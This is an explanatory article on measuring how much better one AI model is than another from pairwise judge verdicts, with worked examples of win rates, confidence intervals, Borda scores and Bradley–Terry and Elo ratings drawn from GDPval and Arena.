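# Estimating how much better one AI model is from pairwise preferences and ranks

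## What a pairwise verdict records, and what "how much better" can mean

Pairwise comparison is a standard way to find out which of two AI models gives better answers. Both models answer the same prompt, and a judge (a person or another AI model) picks the better answer. *From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) traces the idea to Louis Thurstone's 1927 work on comparative judgment and to the statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Public leaderboards now use these verdicts, including Arena's, where visitors vote between two anonymous models (*How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*). Tests of professional work use them too, such as *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which covers 44 occupations.

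A pairwise verdict records which of two answers was preferred, but not by how much. Estimating how much better one model is therefore requires either a definition of "how much better" or an assumption about how quality turns into verdicts. There are several reasonable choices, and they lead to different numbers.

### How a comparison runs

An evaluator draws a prompt from a collection, and models A and B each answer it. A judge reads both answers, ideally without knowing which model wrote which, and decides whether model A won, tied or lost. The evaluator records this verdict and repeats the process with another prompt.

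Pairwise verdicts are affected by small choices such as the order of the answers and the wording of the judge's instructions. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) had AI judges compare systems in both orders and found that a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. Careful evaluators therefore shuffle the order or run every pair both ways. An appendix to *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) includes a prompt that instructs an AI judge to always choose a winner unless the two answers are truly indistinguishable. A judge given this prompt will presumably report fewer ties on the same answers than one allowed to call ties freely.

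"A beats B" always means "A beats B on prompts of this kind". A model that wins on programming prompts and loses on poetry prompts will come out ahead or behind depending on the mix of the two.

Even when the evaluator gets all of this right, the data show only that one answer beat another, not how good either answer was. Anyone who wants a score for each model therefore has to define one first. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) centres on this difficulty.

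### Bare verdicts, graded verdicts and scores

Evaluators collect scores, graded verdicts and bare verdicts, and a single task can yield all three. *Command A* (2025), the technical report on a language model of that name, describes one such task. Annotators see a prompt and two answers. They first score each answer from 1 (flawed) to 5 (perfect). They then give a graded verdict by choosing among five options, from "Completion A is much better" through a tie to "Completion B is much better". Finally, the analysts merge "much better" with "slightly better", which leaves bare verdicts of win, tie or loss.

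A pair of scores or a graded verdict can be reduced to a simple preference, but the scores or the grade can't be recovered from that preference alone. Analysts drop the grades anyway, often for sensible reasons. *Command A* found that using all five grades left the ranking of models unchanged, though offering them made annotators more confident in their ratings.

In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 physicians compared answers from four AI systems on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". (OpenEvidence, which makes one of the systems, sent out the surveys.) The main analysis used only the direction of each verdict. A second analysis counted a win only where the physician strongly preferred a system's answer. This stricter rule necessarily lowered every win rate, but the pattern among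 the systems held. That supports the finding about which systems were ahead. It doesn't show how far ahead they were, because the scale only puts the labels in order and doesn't define "much better" as twice or ten times "slightly better".

Judges are often bad at giving scores, which limits how well scores can measure the distance between models. In *Before the Action* (2026), a benchmark on forming hypotheses, judges assessed submissions both head to head and on a 1–5 rubric. In the scientific domains, 95% to 98% of the rubric assessments were 4.0 or above, which leaves little room to tell good from very good. The two methods agreed on the rough order of the models but not on the fine order. Sood found similar crowding in a public sample of AI-judged answers, where 61% of the judge's scores were exactly 0.85 on a scale that ends at 1. When Anand's judges gave 0–5 scores, real differences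 between systems accounted for less than 5% of the variation on two of four question sets. The judges disagreed far less about which systems were good when they gave head-to-head verdicts.

So there is a decent case for asking only "which is better?" As Sood argues, if the distances in the scores were mostly noise, discarding them loses little. But a verdict can mislead, because a forced choice between near-equal answers still produces a winner and looks as decisive as any other. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models to judge 29 pairs of competitive answers, 50 times each. When the models scored the answers separately, the average gap was 0.19 points out of ten for one judge and 0.36 for the other. When asked to compare the answers, they kept naming winners, and on average 13.6% of the repeated verdicts went against the majority for that same pair. The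 study is small and the judges are old, but there is no reason to think the problem is specific to them.

### Different gaps, identical verdicts

Suppose a perfect instrument could measure the quality of any answer on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Prompt | A's answer | B's answer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| What dose of this medicine is safe? | 90 | 20 | A wins |
| Write a birthday poem | 71 | 70 | A wins |

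The verdict column is the same on both lines, although the gap is 70 points on one and 1 point on the other. Someone who sees only that column cannot tell whether the losing answer made a dangerous mistake or had a slightly weaker rhyme.

The problem gets worse when each model wins on some prompts. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives an example with three prompts. Model A avoids a critical medical error on one of them, an improvement worth 100 units, while Model B has better style on the other two, worth 0.2 units each. B wins two of the three verdicts, but A is better by 99.6 units in total. The paper also proves that no training method that learns only from verdicts can guarantee finding the model its developer would most prefer for every possible set of developer preferences. The theorem is about training, but the reason behind it applies equally to evaluation.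 The same verdicts are compatible with many different sets of gaps, and which model is better overall depends on which set is correct.

Gaps this uneven turn up in real data as well. Whitfill and Slocum asked five people to say how much they would pay to replace the worse of two answers with the better one, and collected over 25,000 such figures. In one case with a high figure, 6.34, the worse answer to a question about data structures was nothing but a spreadsheet error code. In another, with a figure of 0.13, both answers explained the term "nuclear family" accurately and one was merely more formal and informative. As bare verdicts, these are one win each. (Nobody actually paid anything, so the figures are best read as rough indications of strength.)

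If the judge is perfectly consistent, more verdicts would not help. Repeating each comparison in the table a thousand times would just give a thousand wins on each line. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) deliberately assumes an unlimited supply of comparisons with no noise or bias, so that any shortfall must come from the kind of data rather than the amount.

An inconsistent judge provides more information than a consistent one, because how often A wins can suggest how much better it is. The Bradley–Terry model (1952) converts win frequencies into distances. If judges prefer A's poem 55% of the time and A's medical answer 99% of the time, the model assigns the medical answer a larger gap. This conversion is an assumption, and Whitfill and Slocum have a good counterexample. Judges will almost always prefer an answer without an obvious spelling error to the same answer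 with it, and they will also almost always prefer correct medical advice to dangerous advice. The win frequencies are the same, although far more is at stake in the medical case. Most data sets also hold only one verdict per pair of answers, which is too few to estimate a frequency.

That leaves three ways to say how much better one model is. An analyst can report how often it wins, such as 60% of the time, which doesn't measure the gap in quality. The analyst can also estimate that gap from the wins by assuming how the size of the gap affects the win rate. Or the evaluator can go back and collect scores, in which case the result is only as good as the scoring scale.

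### The statistical vocabulary

In *The estimands framework*, Kahan, Hindley and colleagues (2024) distinguish three things that people tend to confuse. Their terms come from medical research but apply well here. The *estimand* is the quantity a study aims to learn, such as the share of all users' prompts on which A would beat B. The *estimator* is the method of calculation, and the *estimate* is the number it produces.

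The distinction matters because one calculation can serve two estimands. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, gives the example of a model's accuracy on a benchmark, which might describe performance on those questions alone or on the wider population of questions like them. The point estimate can be much the same in both cases, but the uncertainty is larger for the wider population because the benchmark's questions are only a sample from it. Two models may therefore differ clearly on the benchmark while the evidence about the wider population is inconclusive.

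A *standard error* expresses that uncertainty. It is the typical amount by which an estimate would vary if the evaluator repeated the whole study with fresh prompts. For a simple average of n independent observations, it equals the standard deviation of the observations (their typical spread around the average) divided by the square root of n:

standard error = standard deviation / √n

Using four times as many prompts halves the standard error if the verdicts are independent. Verdicts on the same prompt often aren't, so we generally learn less from ten verdicts on one prompt than from one verdict on each of ten prompts.

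A *95% confidence interval* is a range around an estimate. With a reasonably large sample, it usually runs from about 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) explains that if researchers computed such intervals repeatedly in valid studies, 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. The 95% therefore describes the procedure, and does not mean that any particular interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value.

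A *p-value* is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if a hypothesis (usually that there is no difference between the models) and every other assumption behind the calculation were true. A p-value of 0.01 does not mean there is a 1% chance that the models are equal. It also does not measure how much better one model is, since even a trivial advantage will give a tiny p-value with enough prompts.

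Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including researchers, clinicians and statisticians, and found persistent misreadings of these statistics in every group. Confidence intervals reduced only some of the errors. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, accordingly puts the size of the difference and its interval ahead of the p-value. Arawjo also recommends taking differences between the models within each prompt, because whatever makes a prompt hard for both then cancels out.

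The last term is *log-odds*. If A wins with probability p, the odds are p / (1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

An even match has odds of 1 to 1 and log-odds of 0. A 75% chance of winning has odds of 3 to 1 and log-odds of about 1.10. A 90% chance has odds of 9 to 1 and log-odds of about 2.20. So the steps from 50% to 75% and from 75% to 90% are the same size in log-odds, though the first covers 25 percentage points and the second covers 15. The Bradley–Terry model treats the log-odds of a win as one AI model's strength minus the other's.

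### Two data sets and four answers

Two small invented data sets make the rival methods easy to compare.

- **Data set 1** has 200 prompts with one verdict each. A wins 96, ties 44 and loses 60.
- **Data set 2** has six prompts. A judge scores both models' answers from 0 to 100, and the differences, A minus B, are 4, −1, 6, 3, −2 and 8.

Six prompts are far too few for a real evaluation (Arawjo's software doesn't report statistics on fewer than 15), but anyone can check the sums by hand.

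There are four main positions on which number to report, and each answers a different question:

1. Report the *win rate*, the share of comparisons that A wins, with each tie counted as half a win: how often does A's answer beat B's?
2. Fit a *latent strength*, an unobserved number for each model whose differences are supposed to determine the chance of winning: how far apart are the models on a scale that predicts who beats whom?
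3. Use ranks to estimate a *shift*, on the assumption that the two models' scores have the same distribution except that one constant moves it up or down: how large is that constant?
4. Score each answer separately and subtract one model's average from the other's: how many points better is A on average?

Data set 1 is enough to calculate the win rate and, given the assumption, to estimate latent strength. Calculating a shift in points or a difference of averages requires scores like those in data set 2. These measures can give very different pictures of A's lead. In the example of the medicine and the poem, the win rate counts A's two wins equally, but nearly all of A's lead in average score comes from the question about the dose.

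## First view: report the win rate itself

The simplest answer to "how much better is A?" is the win rate. If A's win rate over B is 59%, then A has about a 59% chance of winning on another prompt of the same kind with the same kind of judge, counting a tie as half a win. Anyone can check this figure by drawing more prompts and counting the results. A claim that A is "0.36 units stronger" can't be checked this way, because nobody observes strength directly.

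The win rate also requires no scale of quality, which is why some medical researchers use it. A death is worse than a stay in hospital, but there is no agreed number of hospital stays that equals one death. *Adjusted Win Ratio with Stratification* (Gasparyan, Folkvaljon and colleagues, 2019) describes a method for heart failure trials that only requires the outcomes to be ranked from best to worst. The statistician compares patients who got the treatment with patients who got a placebo, records who fared better in each pairing, and reports how often the treated patient did.

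### Four numbers from the same counts

Let W, T and L be the numbers of wins, ties and losses for model A, and let n be their total. In data set 1, W is 96, T is 44, L is 60 and n is 200. Analysts turn these counts into several different measures:

| Measure | Formula | Data set 1 | Value for an even match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | (W + T/2) / n | 118 / 200 = 59% | 50% |
| Net win rate | (W − L) / n | 36 / 200 = 18 points | 0 |
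| Win ratio | W / L | 96 / 60 = 1.6 | 1 |
| Win odds | (W + T/2) / (L + T/2) | 118 / 82 = 1.44 | 1 |

The win rate, net win rate and win odds all contain the same information. The net win rate is twice the win rate minus one, and the win odds are the win rate divided by one minus the win rate (59 to 41). The win ratio leaves out ties, so on its own it can make a rare advantage look large. If data set 1 had 440 ties instead of 44, the win ratio would still be 1.6, but the win rate would fall to 53% and the net win rate to 6 points.

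Authors use these names inconsistently. Gasparyan and colleagues use "win ratio" for the quantity that the table calls win odds, so it's worth checking the formulas before comparing figures from two papers.

They also give a good reason for counting a tie as half a win. Suppose one treatment always produces an outcome of 1, while another produces 1 in 80% of cases and 2 in the rest. The second treatment is never worse, yet it wins only 20% of comparisons, which looks like a heavy defeat. Crediting it with half of the ties gives 60%. (Other tie encodings exist, and the choice can change the headline a lot.)

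The inverse of the net win rate is what doctors call the number needed to treat, the number of patients who must get a treatment for one more of them to benefit. For data set 1 it is 1 / 0.18, or about 5.6, so someone who switches from B to A can expect one more win than loss for every five or six prompts.

### How uncertain the 59% is

To get a standard error, give each verdict a score of 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss. The average score is the win rate, 0.59. The variance of the scores is the average of their squares minus the square of their average:

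average of the squares = (96 × 1 + 44 × ¼ + 60 × 0) / 200 = 0.535

variance = 0.535 − 0.59² = 0.187

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, 0.432, and dividing it by √200 gives a standard error of 0.031, or 3.1 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is 59% plus or minus 6 points, or 53% to 65%. Treating the 59% as the result of 200 coin flips would give a standard error of 3.5 points, which is slightly too large because a tie's score is close to the average and adds little to the spread.

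This interval can be converted into intervals for the other measures. Doubling each endpoint's distance from 50% gives a net win rate between 6 and 30 points, and converting the endpoints to odds gives win odds between 1.13 and 1.86. These intervals assume that the 200 verdicts are independent, which is plausible when each comes from a different prompt.

The *sign test* asks a narrower question: could two evenly matched models have produced a split this lopsided? It sets the ties aside, since they favour neither model, and treats the 156 decisive verdicts as coin flips. A fair coin would give 78 wins on average, with a standard deviation of √156 / 2, or 6.24. Model A has 96 wins, which is 18 more than expected:

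z = (96 − 78) / 6.24 ≈ 2.9

The simple formula (W − L) / √(W + L) gives the same number. A z of 2.9 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.004, so a result this lopsided would be unlikely if the two models were evenly matched. With ten times as many verdicts in the same proportions, z would rise to 9.1, but the win rate would still be 59%.

Some evaluators report only the share of decisive verdicts that A won, here 96 of 156, or 61.5%. The usual interval for a share like this is the *Wilson interval*, which the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927. The textbook method calculates a standard error from the observed share and goes 1.96 of them in each direction. Wilson's method instead goes through every possible true share and keeps those that the data don't contradict. A candidate share p stays in the interval if the observed share lies within 1.96 standard errors of it, where the standard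 error is the one that would hold if p were true:

|0.615 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / 156)

Solving for p gives a Wilson interval of 53.7% to 68.8%. The textbook method gives nearly the same interval, 53.9% to 69.2%, but the two methods differ greatly when results are one-sided. If A wins 20 verdicts out of 20, the textbook standard error is zero, so the textbook interval is an absurd 100% to 100%, while Wilson's is 84% to 100%. Dividing each end of the Wilson interval by one minus itself gives an interval for the win ratio, which is 1.16 to 2.21 for data set 1.

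### GDPval

The most ambitious use of a win rate so far is probably GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work. Patwardhan and colleagues took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and chose 44 mostly digital occupations within them that account for a large share of wages. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, each with a finished product to compare against. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours. In one example from the conference poster, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to write the club's procedure for handling reservations.

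The published results come from a "gold" subset of 220 tasks, five per occupation. Other professionals in the same occupation received the request and its reference files, then ranked unlabelled pieces of work, some by a model and some by a human expert. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Every model did every task three times, and three experts graded each attempt. This gives each model nine verdicts per task and 1,980 in total, not all of them independent.

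Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that the blinding was imperfect. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. Two expert graders gave the same verdict 71% of the time.

In the original 2025 results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came first. Graders judged 47.6% of its work to be as good as the human expert's or better. This figure counts each tie as a full win, so it is higher than the win rate in the table above, and a model exactly as good as the experts would score more than 50%.

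A figure like this can go straight into a practical calculation. Patwardhan and colleagues consider an expert who asks a model to do a task, reviews the result, and does the whole job alone if the result isn't good enough. If w is the model's win rate, then:

expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − w) × expert's own time

The gold tasks take an expert 404 minutes on average, and a review takes 109. GPT-5 takes four or five minutes and has a win rate of 39%, so the expected time is about 360 minutes and the expert works 1.12 times as fast. GPT-4o wins only 12.5% of the time, so an expert who tries it first works at 0.87 times the normal speed, because most of the reviews are wasted. GPT-5 would break even at a win rate of about 28%. The formula assumes that the expert redoes every losing piece of work, though some of it may be usable. The formula uses a probability, so a latent strength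 or a shift in points would have to be converted back into one first.

Scores rose quickly after that. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reported 70.9% wins or ties for GPT-5.2 Thinking. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The December announcement is the most informative of these because its appendix reports the result in more than one way. GPT-5.2 Thinking won or tied 70.9% of comparisons and clearly won 49.8%, so it tied 21.1% and lost 29.1%. Its win rate with ties as half was therefore about 60%, and its net win rate was about 21 points. The same verdicts can thus give a score of 50%, 60% or 71%, depending on how ties are counted. OpenAI also lists 61.0%, labelled "no ties", without explaining it. Dropping the ties would give 63.1%, so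 perhaps the graders had to pick a winner. The appendix gives GPT-5 38.8% wins or ties and 35.5% clear wins, which suggests that the 39% in the time calculation included ties. Using 35.5% instead would reduce the speed-up from 1.12 to 1.08.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks benchmarks, takes its figures from GDPval's public leaderboard, which reports both the win rate and the rate of wins plus ties. Epoch's chart shows the win rate by default, while OpenAI's announcements lead with wins plus ties. Readers who don't check the labels may think one of them has made a mistake.

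In July 2026 the headline result changed. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports Elo ratings, a scale borrowed from chess, and has no row for wins or ties against experts. The ratings come from GDPval-AA v2, a version of the test run by the testing company Artificial Analysis in which models compete against each other. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 1,759.6, GPT-5.6 Sol 1,747.8 and GPT-5.5 1,493.7. The launch tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* list no separate GDPval result of either kind.

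According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version runs each model once on the 220 tasks and has a panel of judges compare the results in pairs. In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first at 1866, plus or minus 26. Meta's Muse Wonder Full had 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro had 1856, so the order of the top three is uncertain. These ratings are calculated from wins and losses, but they are no longer win rates. They also don't measure how often a model beats a professional, which was the original appeal of GDPval.

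### Several opponents at once

On a leaderboard with many models, a win rate needs an opponent, and one solution is to average over all of them. The result is a *Borda score*, after Jean-Charles de Borda, an eighteenth-century French mathematician who proposed a similar rule for elections. With K models, A's score is:

Borda score of A = (P(A beats B) + P(A beats C) + …) / (K − 1)

Every opponent gets the same weight, no matter how many games A played against it. This is better than pooling all of A's games, which would inflate the win rate of a model that mostly played weak opponents.

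The score still depends on which other models are on the list. Suppose A beats B 59% of the time, A beats C 70% of the time, and B beats C 85% of the time. A's Borda score is 64.5% and B's is 63%, so A leads. Now C's developer releases a near-copy of C that gets the same results. A's score becomes 66.3% and B's becomes 70.3%, so B leads, although A still beats B 59% of the time. Anyone who publishes Borda scores should therefore fix the set of opponents beforehand and also publish the win rate for each pair.

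Borda scores are also harder to estimate than they look. On a public leaderboard most prompts have a verdict on just one pair of models, and none on the other pairs. Frauen and colleagues handle this by first defining the target and only then working out how to estimate it. For any prompt X, there is some probability that a judge would prefer one model, prefer the other or call a tie. Call the full set of these probabilities, for every pair of models, μ(X). The analyst chooses a formula F that turns the probabilities into scores, and the estimand is the average over all prompts:

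θ = E[F(μ(X))]

If F is the Borda formula, θ is the list of Borda scores. Other choices of F give other kinds of ranking, including one that matches the Bradley–Terry strengths whenever the Bradley–Terry model is true. But the definition doesn't require AI models to have strengths, so it still makes sense if A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A.

The obvious way to estimate θ is to train a machine-learning model to predict the missing verdicts and then average its predictions. The trouble is that any bias in the predictions goes straight into the scores. Frauen and colleagues add a correction from the verdicts that judges did give. In the simplest case, a win rate between two models, the estimate is the average over all prompts of:

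prediction + (verdict − prediction) / (chance that the prompt gets a verdict)

The second term is zero where there is no verdict. Suppose the predictor gives A a 70% chance on every prompt, judges see a random half of the prompts, and A wins 59% of those. The uncorrected estimate is 70%. On the judged half, the verdicts fall short of the predictions by 11 points on average. Dividing by one half doubles that to 22 points, and averaging over all prompts, with zeros for the unjudged half, brings it back to 11. The corrected estimate is therefore 59%, the win rate on the judged half. If every prompt has a verdict, the prediction cancels out and the formula reduces to the plain win rate.

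A real predictor is more useful than this one because its accuracy varies by prompt, and a good one reduces the noise. It can take an AI judge's opinion as an input without anyone having to trust the judge. The method trains the predictor on one part of the data and applies it to another, so that it never predicts outcomes it was trained on.

In simulations with 1,000 prompts, where the true scores are known, the 95% intervals around uncorrected Borda scores contained the true value in only 17% of runs, compared with 94% for the corrected intervals. Increasing the number of prompts to 3,000 didn't help the uncorrected intervals, which contained the true value in 15% of runs. Frauen and colleagues then applied both methods to 32,980 real prompts from Chatbot Arena, with 20 models. The two methods gave similar scores, but the uncorrected intervals were extremely narrow. Their poor coverage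 in the simulations suggests they were too narrow.

The method assumes that, once the analyst accounts for a prompt's recorded features, the choice of which pair to judge is unrelated to what the verdict would be. That fails if, say, visitors tend to vote only when one answer is outrageous. Pairs that rarely meet also cause trouble, because dividing by a tiny chance lets a few verdicts change the result a lot. Avoiding a strength model can also make the estimate less accurate. In another simulation, an estimator that assumed the Bradley–Terry model was the most accurate when the verdicts followed that model, but the more flexible estimator did better when they didn't.

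### Objections

A win rate depends on the opponent. GPT-5.5's 84.9% and GPT-5.4's 83.0% are both scores against human experts, so a buyer can't tell from them which model to choose. If each figure came from one verdict per task, both models would have matched or beaten the expert on the same 68% or more of the tasks. GPT-5.4 could have done better than GPT-5.5 on most of those tasks and still have scored lower against the experts.

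A defender of the win rate can accept this. How often A beats B depends on B as well as A, and someone thinking of replacing B with A wants exactly that number. They should compare the two models directly rather than infer the win rate from each model's results against a third. With dozens of models, comparing every pair takes a lot of judgments, and a Borda score against a fixed set of opponents is then a reasonable compromise.

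Differences in win rate are also harder to interpret near 100%. A model that wins 99% of the time loses half as often as one that wins 98%, though their win rates differ by only one point. With one verdict on each of 220 tasks, the standard error at 98% is about 0.9 points, so GDPval in that form couldn't reliably tell the two models apart. Patwardhan and colleagues anticipated this problem and argue that the metric has no upper limit, because evaluators can replace the human experts with ever stronger models.

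Reporting win rates against one fixed opponent works, and GDPval-AA now does something close to it. But scores from before and after a change of opponent or method can't be compared directly. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 a rating of 1932 on the first GDPval-AA, while the July table for version 2 lists the same model at 1759.6. This drop is not evidence that the model got worse. The reference point has also changed. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, version 2 put human experts at roughly 1000, whereas Artificial Analysis now sets one AI model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600. To keep a continuous record, an evaluator has to run the old opponent alongside the new one for a while.

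The most serious objection is that a win rate doesn't reflect the size of each win. Gasparyan and colleagues give an example with two bell-shaped distributions of outcomes, one of them a point higher on average. If both have a standard deviation of 1, the better group wins 76% of comparisons. If the better group's standard deviation is 2, it wins only 67%, although its average lead is still one point. A win rate therefore mixes up how large the lead is with how consistent it is. (They compare separate groups of patients. When two models answer the same prompts, the spread that matters is that of the differences within each prompt.)

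They also show when the win rate at least picks the right winner. If the gaps between the two sides are spread symmetrically around their average, the side with a win rate above 50% also has the higher average. The win rate picks the wrong model in Whitfill and Slocum's example of the critical medical error because the gaps there are about as asymmetric as possible.

Supporters of this view reply that many decisions don't depend on the size of the win. A company that wants users to prefer its new model to its old one can count every preference equally. An evaluator who cares about size can also set a higher bar for a win, as Feng and colleagues did when they counted only strong preferences, or ask experts how bad the losses were, as Patwardhan and colleagues did for GPT-5. But both remedies go beyond the plain win rate, and evaluating a medical assistant requires them.

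## Second view: fit a latent strength to each model

A win rate describes one pairing, and a leaderboard with 100 models has 4,950 pairings, most of which will have few verdicts or none. The second view replaces the win rates with one latent strength per model. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that this leaves only n − 1 free parameters for n models, so 99 instead of 4,950.

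Fitting a latent strength to each model is useful because it puts every model on the same scale. Verdicts against shared opponents then help to compare two models that have rarely been compared directly. We can also use the strengths to predict the results of match-ups that nobody has run, which a table of win rates can't do on its own.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Ernst Zermelo introduced the standard model in 1929, and Bradley and Terry later formalised it. Each AI model i has a positive strength γᵢ, and:

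P(i beats j) = γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ)

A model with strength 3 therefore beats a model with strength 1 three times out of four. Statisticians usually work with the logarithm, u = ln γ, which gives a simpler rule:

log-odds that i beats j = uᵢ − uⱼ

One way to derive the rule is with a location-shift model, in which each answer's quality is the AI model's strength plus random noise that has the same distribution for every AI model.

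With only two models, the rule just converts the win rate to different units. In data set 1, A's win rate of 59% has log-odds of 0.36, so A is 0.36 units stronger than B.

The assumption starts to matter with a third model. Suppose A beats B 59% of the time, B beats C 85% of the time, and nobody has compared A with C. The log-odds of these two win rates are 0.36 and 1.73. Under the assumption, they add, so A is 2.10 units stronger than C and should beat it 89% of the time.

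The same sum helps the buyer from the previous section, who knew only that GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% against human experts and GPT-5.4 scored 83.0%. If these were win rates, GPT-5.5 should beat GPT-5.4 in about 53.5% of direct comparisons. (They count ties as wins, so this is rough.)

### How to fit the strengths

The usual method is *maximum likelihood*: find the strengths that would make the observed verdicts most probable. In practice, the computer maximises the logarithm of that probability:

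log-likelihood = sum over all verdicts of ln P(the winner beats the loser)

*SciArena* (2025), a platform for comparing answers about scientific literature, treats this as a logistic regression. Each verdict becomes a row of data with +1 for the first model, −1 for the second and 0 for all the others, and the regression coefficients are the strengths. *RankJudge* (2026) instead repeats one update until the numbers stop changing:

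new γᵢ = (total wins of i) / (sum over opponents k of nᵢₖ / (γᵢ + γₖ))

Here nᵢₖ is the number of verdicts between i and k. Suppose A and C are now compared directly, and A wins 70% of the time instead of the predicted 89%. The three win rates are then the same as in the discussion of Borda scores. With 100 verdicts per pair, A has 129 wins, B has 126 and C has 45. If every strength starts at 1, the first update gives 1.29, 1.26 and 0.45, and the second gives 1.33, 1.29 and 0.39. The strengths converge to 1.34, 1.28 and 0.38.

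| Pairing | Observed win rate | Fitted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 59% | 51% |
| A against C | 70% | 78% |
| B against C | 85% | 77% |

The fitted strengths reproduce each model's total wins exactly, but they miss the win rate in every pairing by about 8 percentage points. No three strengths could match all three win rates.

Only differences between strengths affect the predictions. Adding 10 to every u leaves every win probability unchanged, so the verdicts can't determine the overall level, and the analyst has to choose it. Some analysts set the average to zero, while Arena's public code fixed the score of one old model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114. A score of 1,500 is therefore meaningful only when compared with another score from the same fit.

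The comparisons also have to connect all the models. If one group of models was never compared with the rest, the analyst could add 500 points to every rating in that group without making the observed verdicts any less likely.

### From points to probabilities

Leaderboards usually multiply the log-strengths by 400 / ln 10, or about 174, and add a constant. The result is on the Elo scale, where a lead of d points means:

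P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

| Lead in Elo points | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 10 | 51.4% |
| 30 | 54.3% |
| 63 | 59.0% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 76.0% |
| 400 | 90.9% |

These probabilities are lower than many readers would guess. A 30-point lead means one more win than loss in about every 12 comparisons. The top two models on GDPval-AA in late November were 9 points apart, which gives the leader a 51.3% chance of winning a comparison.

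For data set 1, the standard error of 3.1 percentage points becomes 22 Elo points. A's lead over B is 63 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 20 to 106, so 200 verdicts are too few to distinguish a modest lead from a large one.

### Elo updating

The physicist Arpad Elo designed his system for chess players, whose strength changes over time. It doesn't fit all the results together. Instead, it adjusts both ratings after each game, as Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *Ranking Unraveled*, describe:

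new rating = old rating + k × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss. The expected result is the probability from the formula above, and k controls how fast ratings move.

Because recent games count for more, the order of the games affects the final ratings. Suppose A and B both start at 1,000 points, k is 32, and each wins one game. If A wins first, A rises to 1,016 and then falls to 998.5. If A loses first, it ends at 1,001.5. Bradley–Terry gives A and B equal strengths in both cases, which makes more sense for AI models that don't change between games.

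Arena started with Elo updating and then switched to Bradley–Terry. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that Bradley–Terry is better for statistical estimation. Many leaderboards still call their scores "Elo" although they use only the Elo scale.

Bradley–Terry doesn't always predict better than Elo. Daynauth and colleagues took nearly 245,000 Arena match-ups between 57 models and looked at cases where A usually beat B and B usually beat C. Bradley–Terry ranked the three in that order 77% of the time, and Elo did so 68% of the time. But when they held back a quarter of the data and predicted who would win, Elo did better, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) of 0.90 against 0.82. They think Bradley–Terry overrated models with lopsided records, such as GPT-4 Turbo. On a smaller data set where every model played about equally often, the two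 methods tied at 0.87. These results count against a view whose main attraction is prediction, although Elo ratings still depend on the order of the match-ups.

When only the order of the models is needed, the choice of method often matters little. *DashArena* (2026), which tests models on building data dashboards, ranked eight models by Bradley–Terry, by a similar statistical model with normally distributed noise, and by average win rate. All three methods gave the same order.

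### How Arena calculates its scores

Arena is the best-known user of this method. When it was called LMArena, it published the code behind its leaderboards as the Arena-Rank package, which fits a Bradley–Terry model and can include other features of each comparison. The package counts a tie as half a win for each side.

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records two changes in July 2025. One was reweighting, which makes each vote count less the more often its type of battle appears in the data. This matters when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, because the fit then depends on how often each pair of models is compared. In the three-model example, weighting each pairing equally puts A only 8 points ahead of B. If the data contained thousands of A–B votes and few others, an unweighted fit would put A nearly 63 points ahead, close to the direct A–B result. Equal weighting at least gives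 the score a stable definition, but it widened the intervals because some votes now count far more than others.

Arena also changed how it calculates the intervals. It used to do this by *bootstrapping*, drawing thousands of random samples from the votes and fitting the model again to each one. It now uses a formula that gives almost the same intervals with much less computing.

On many leaderboards, Arena also applies *style control*. The model includes differences in length and formatting between the two answers:

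log-odds that A wins = u_A − u_B + b × (difference in style)

The coefficient b captures voters' average preference for, for example, longer answers, and the strengths account for the rest. The scores then estimate how often A would win if both answers had the same style. This differs from the plain win rate and isn't always a better quantity to estimate, since an answer may be longer because it contains more useful information. In August 2025, Arena returned to plain Bradley–Terry for its search leaderboard because style had different effects in search.

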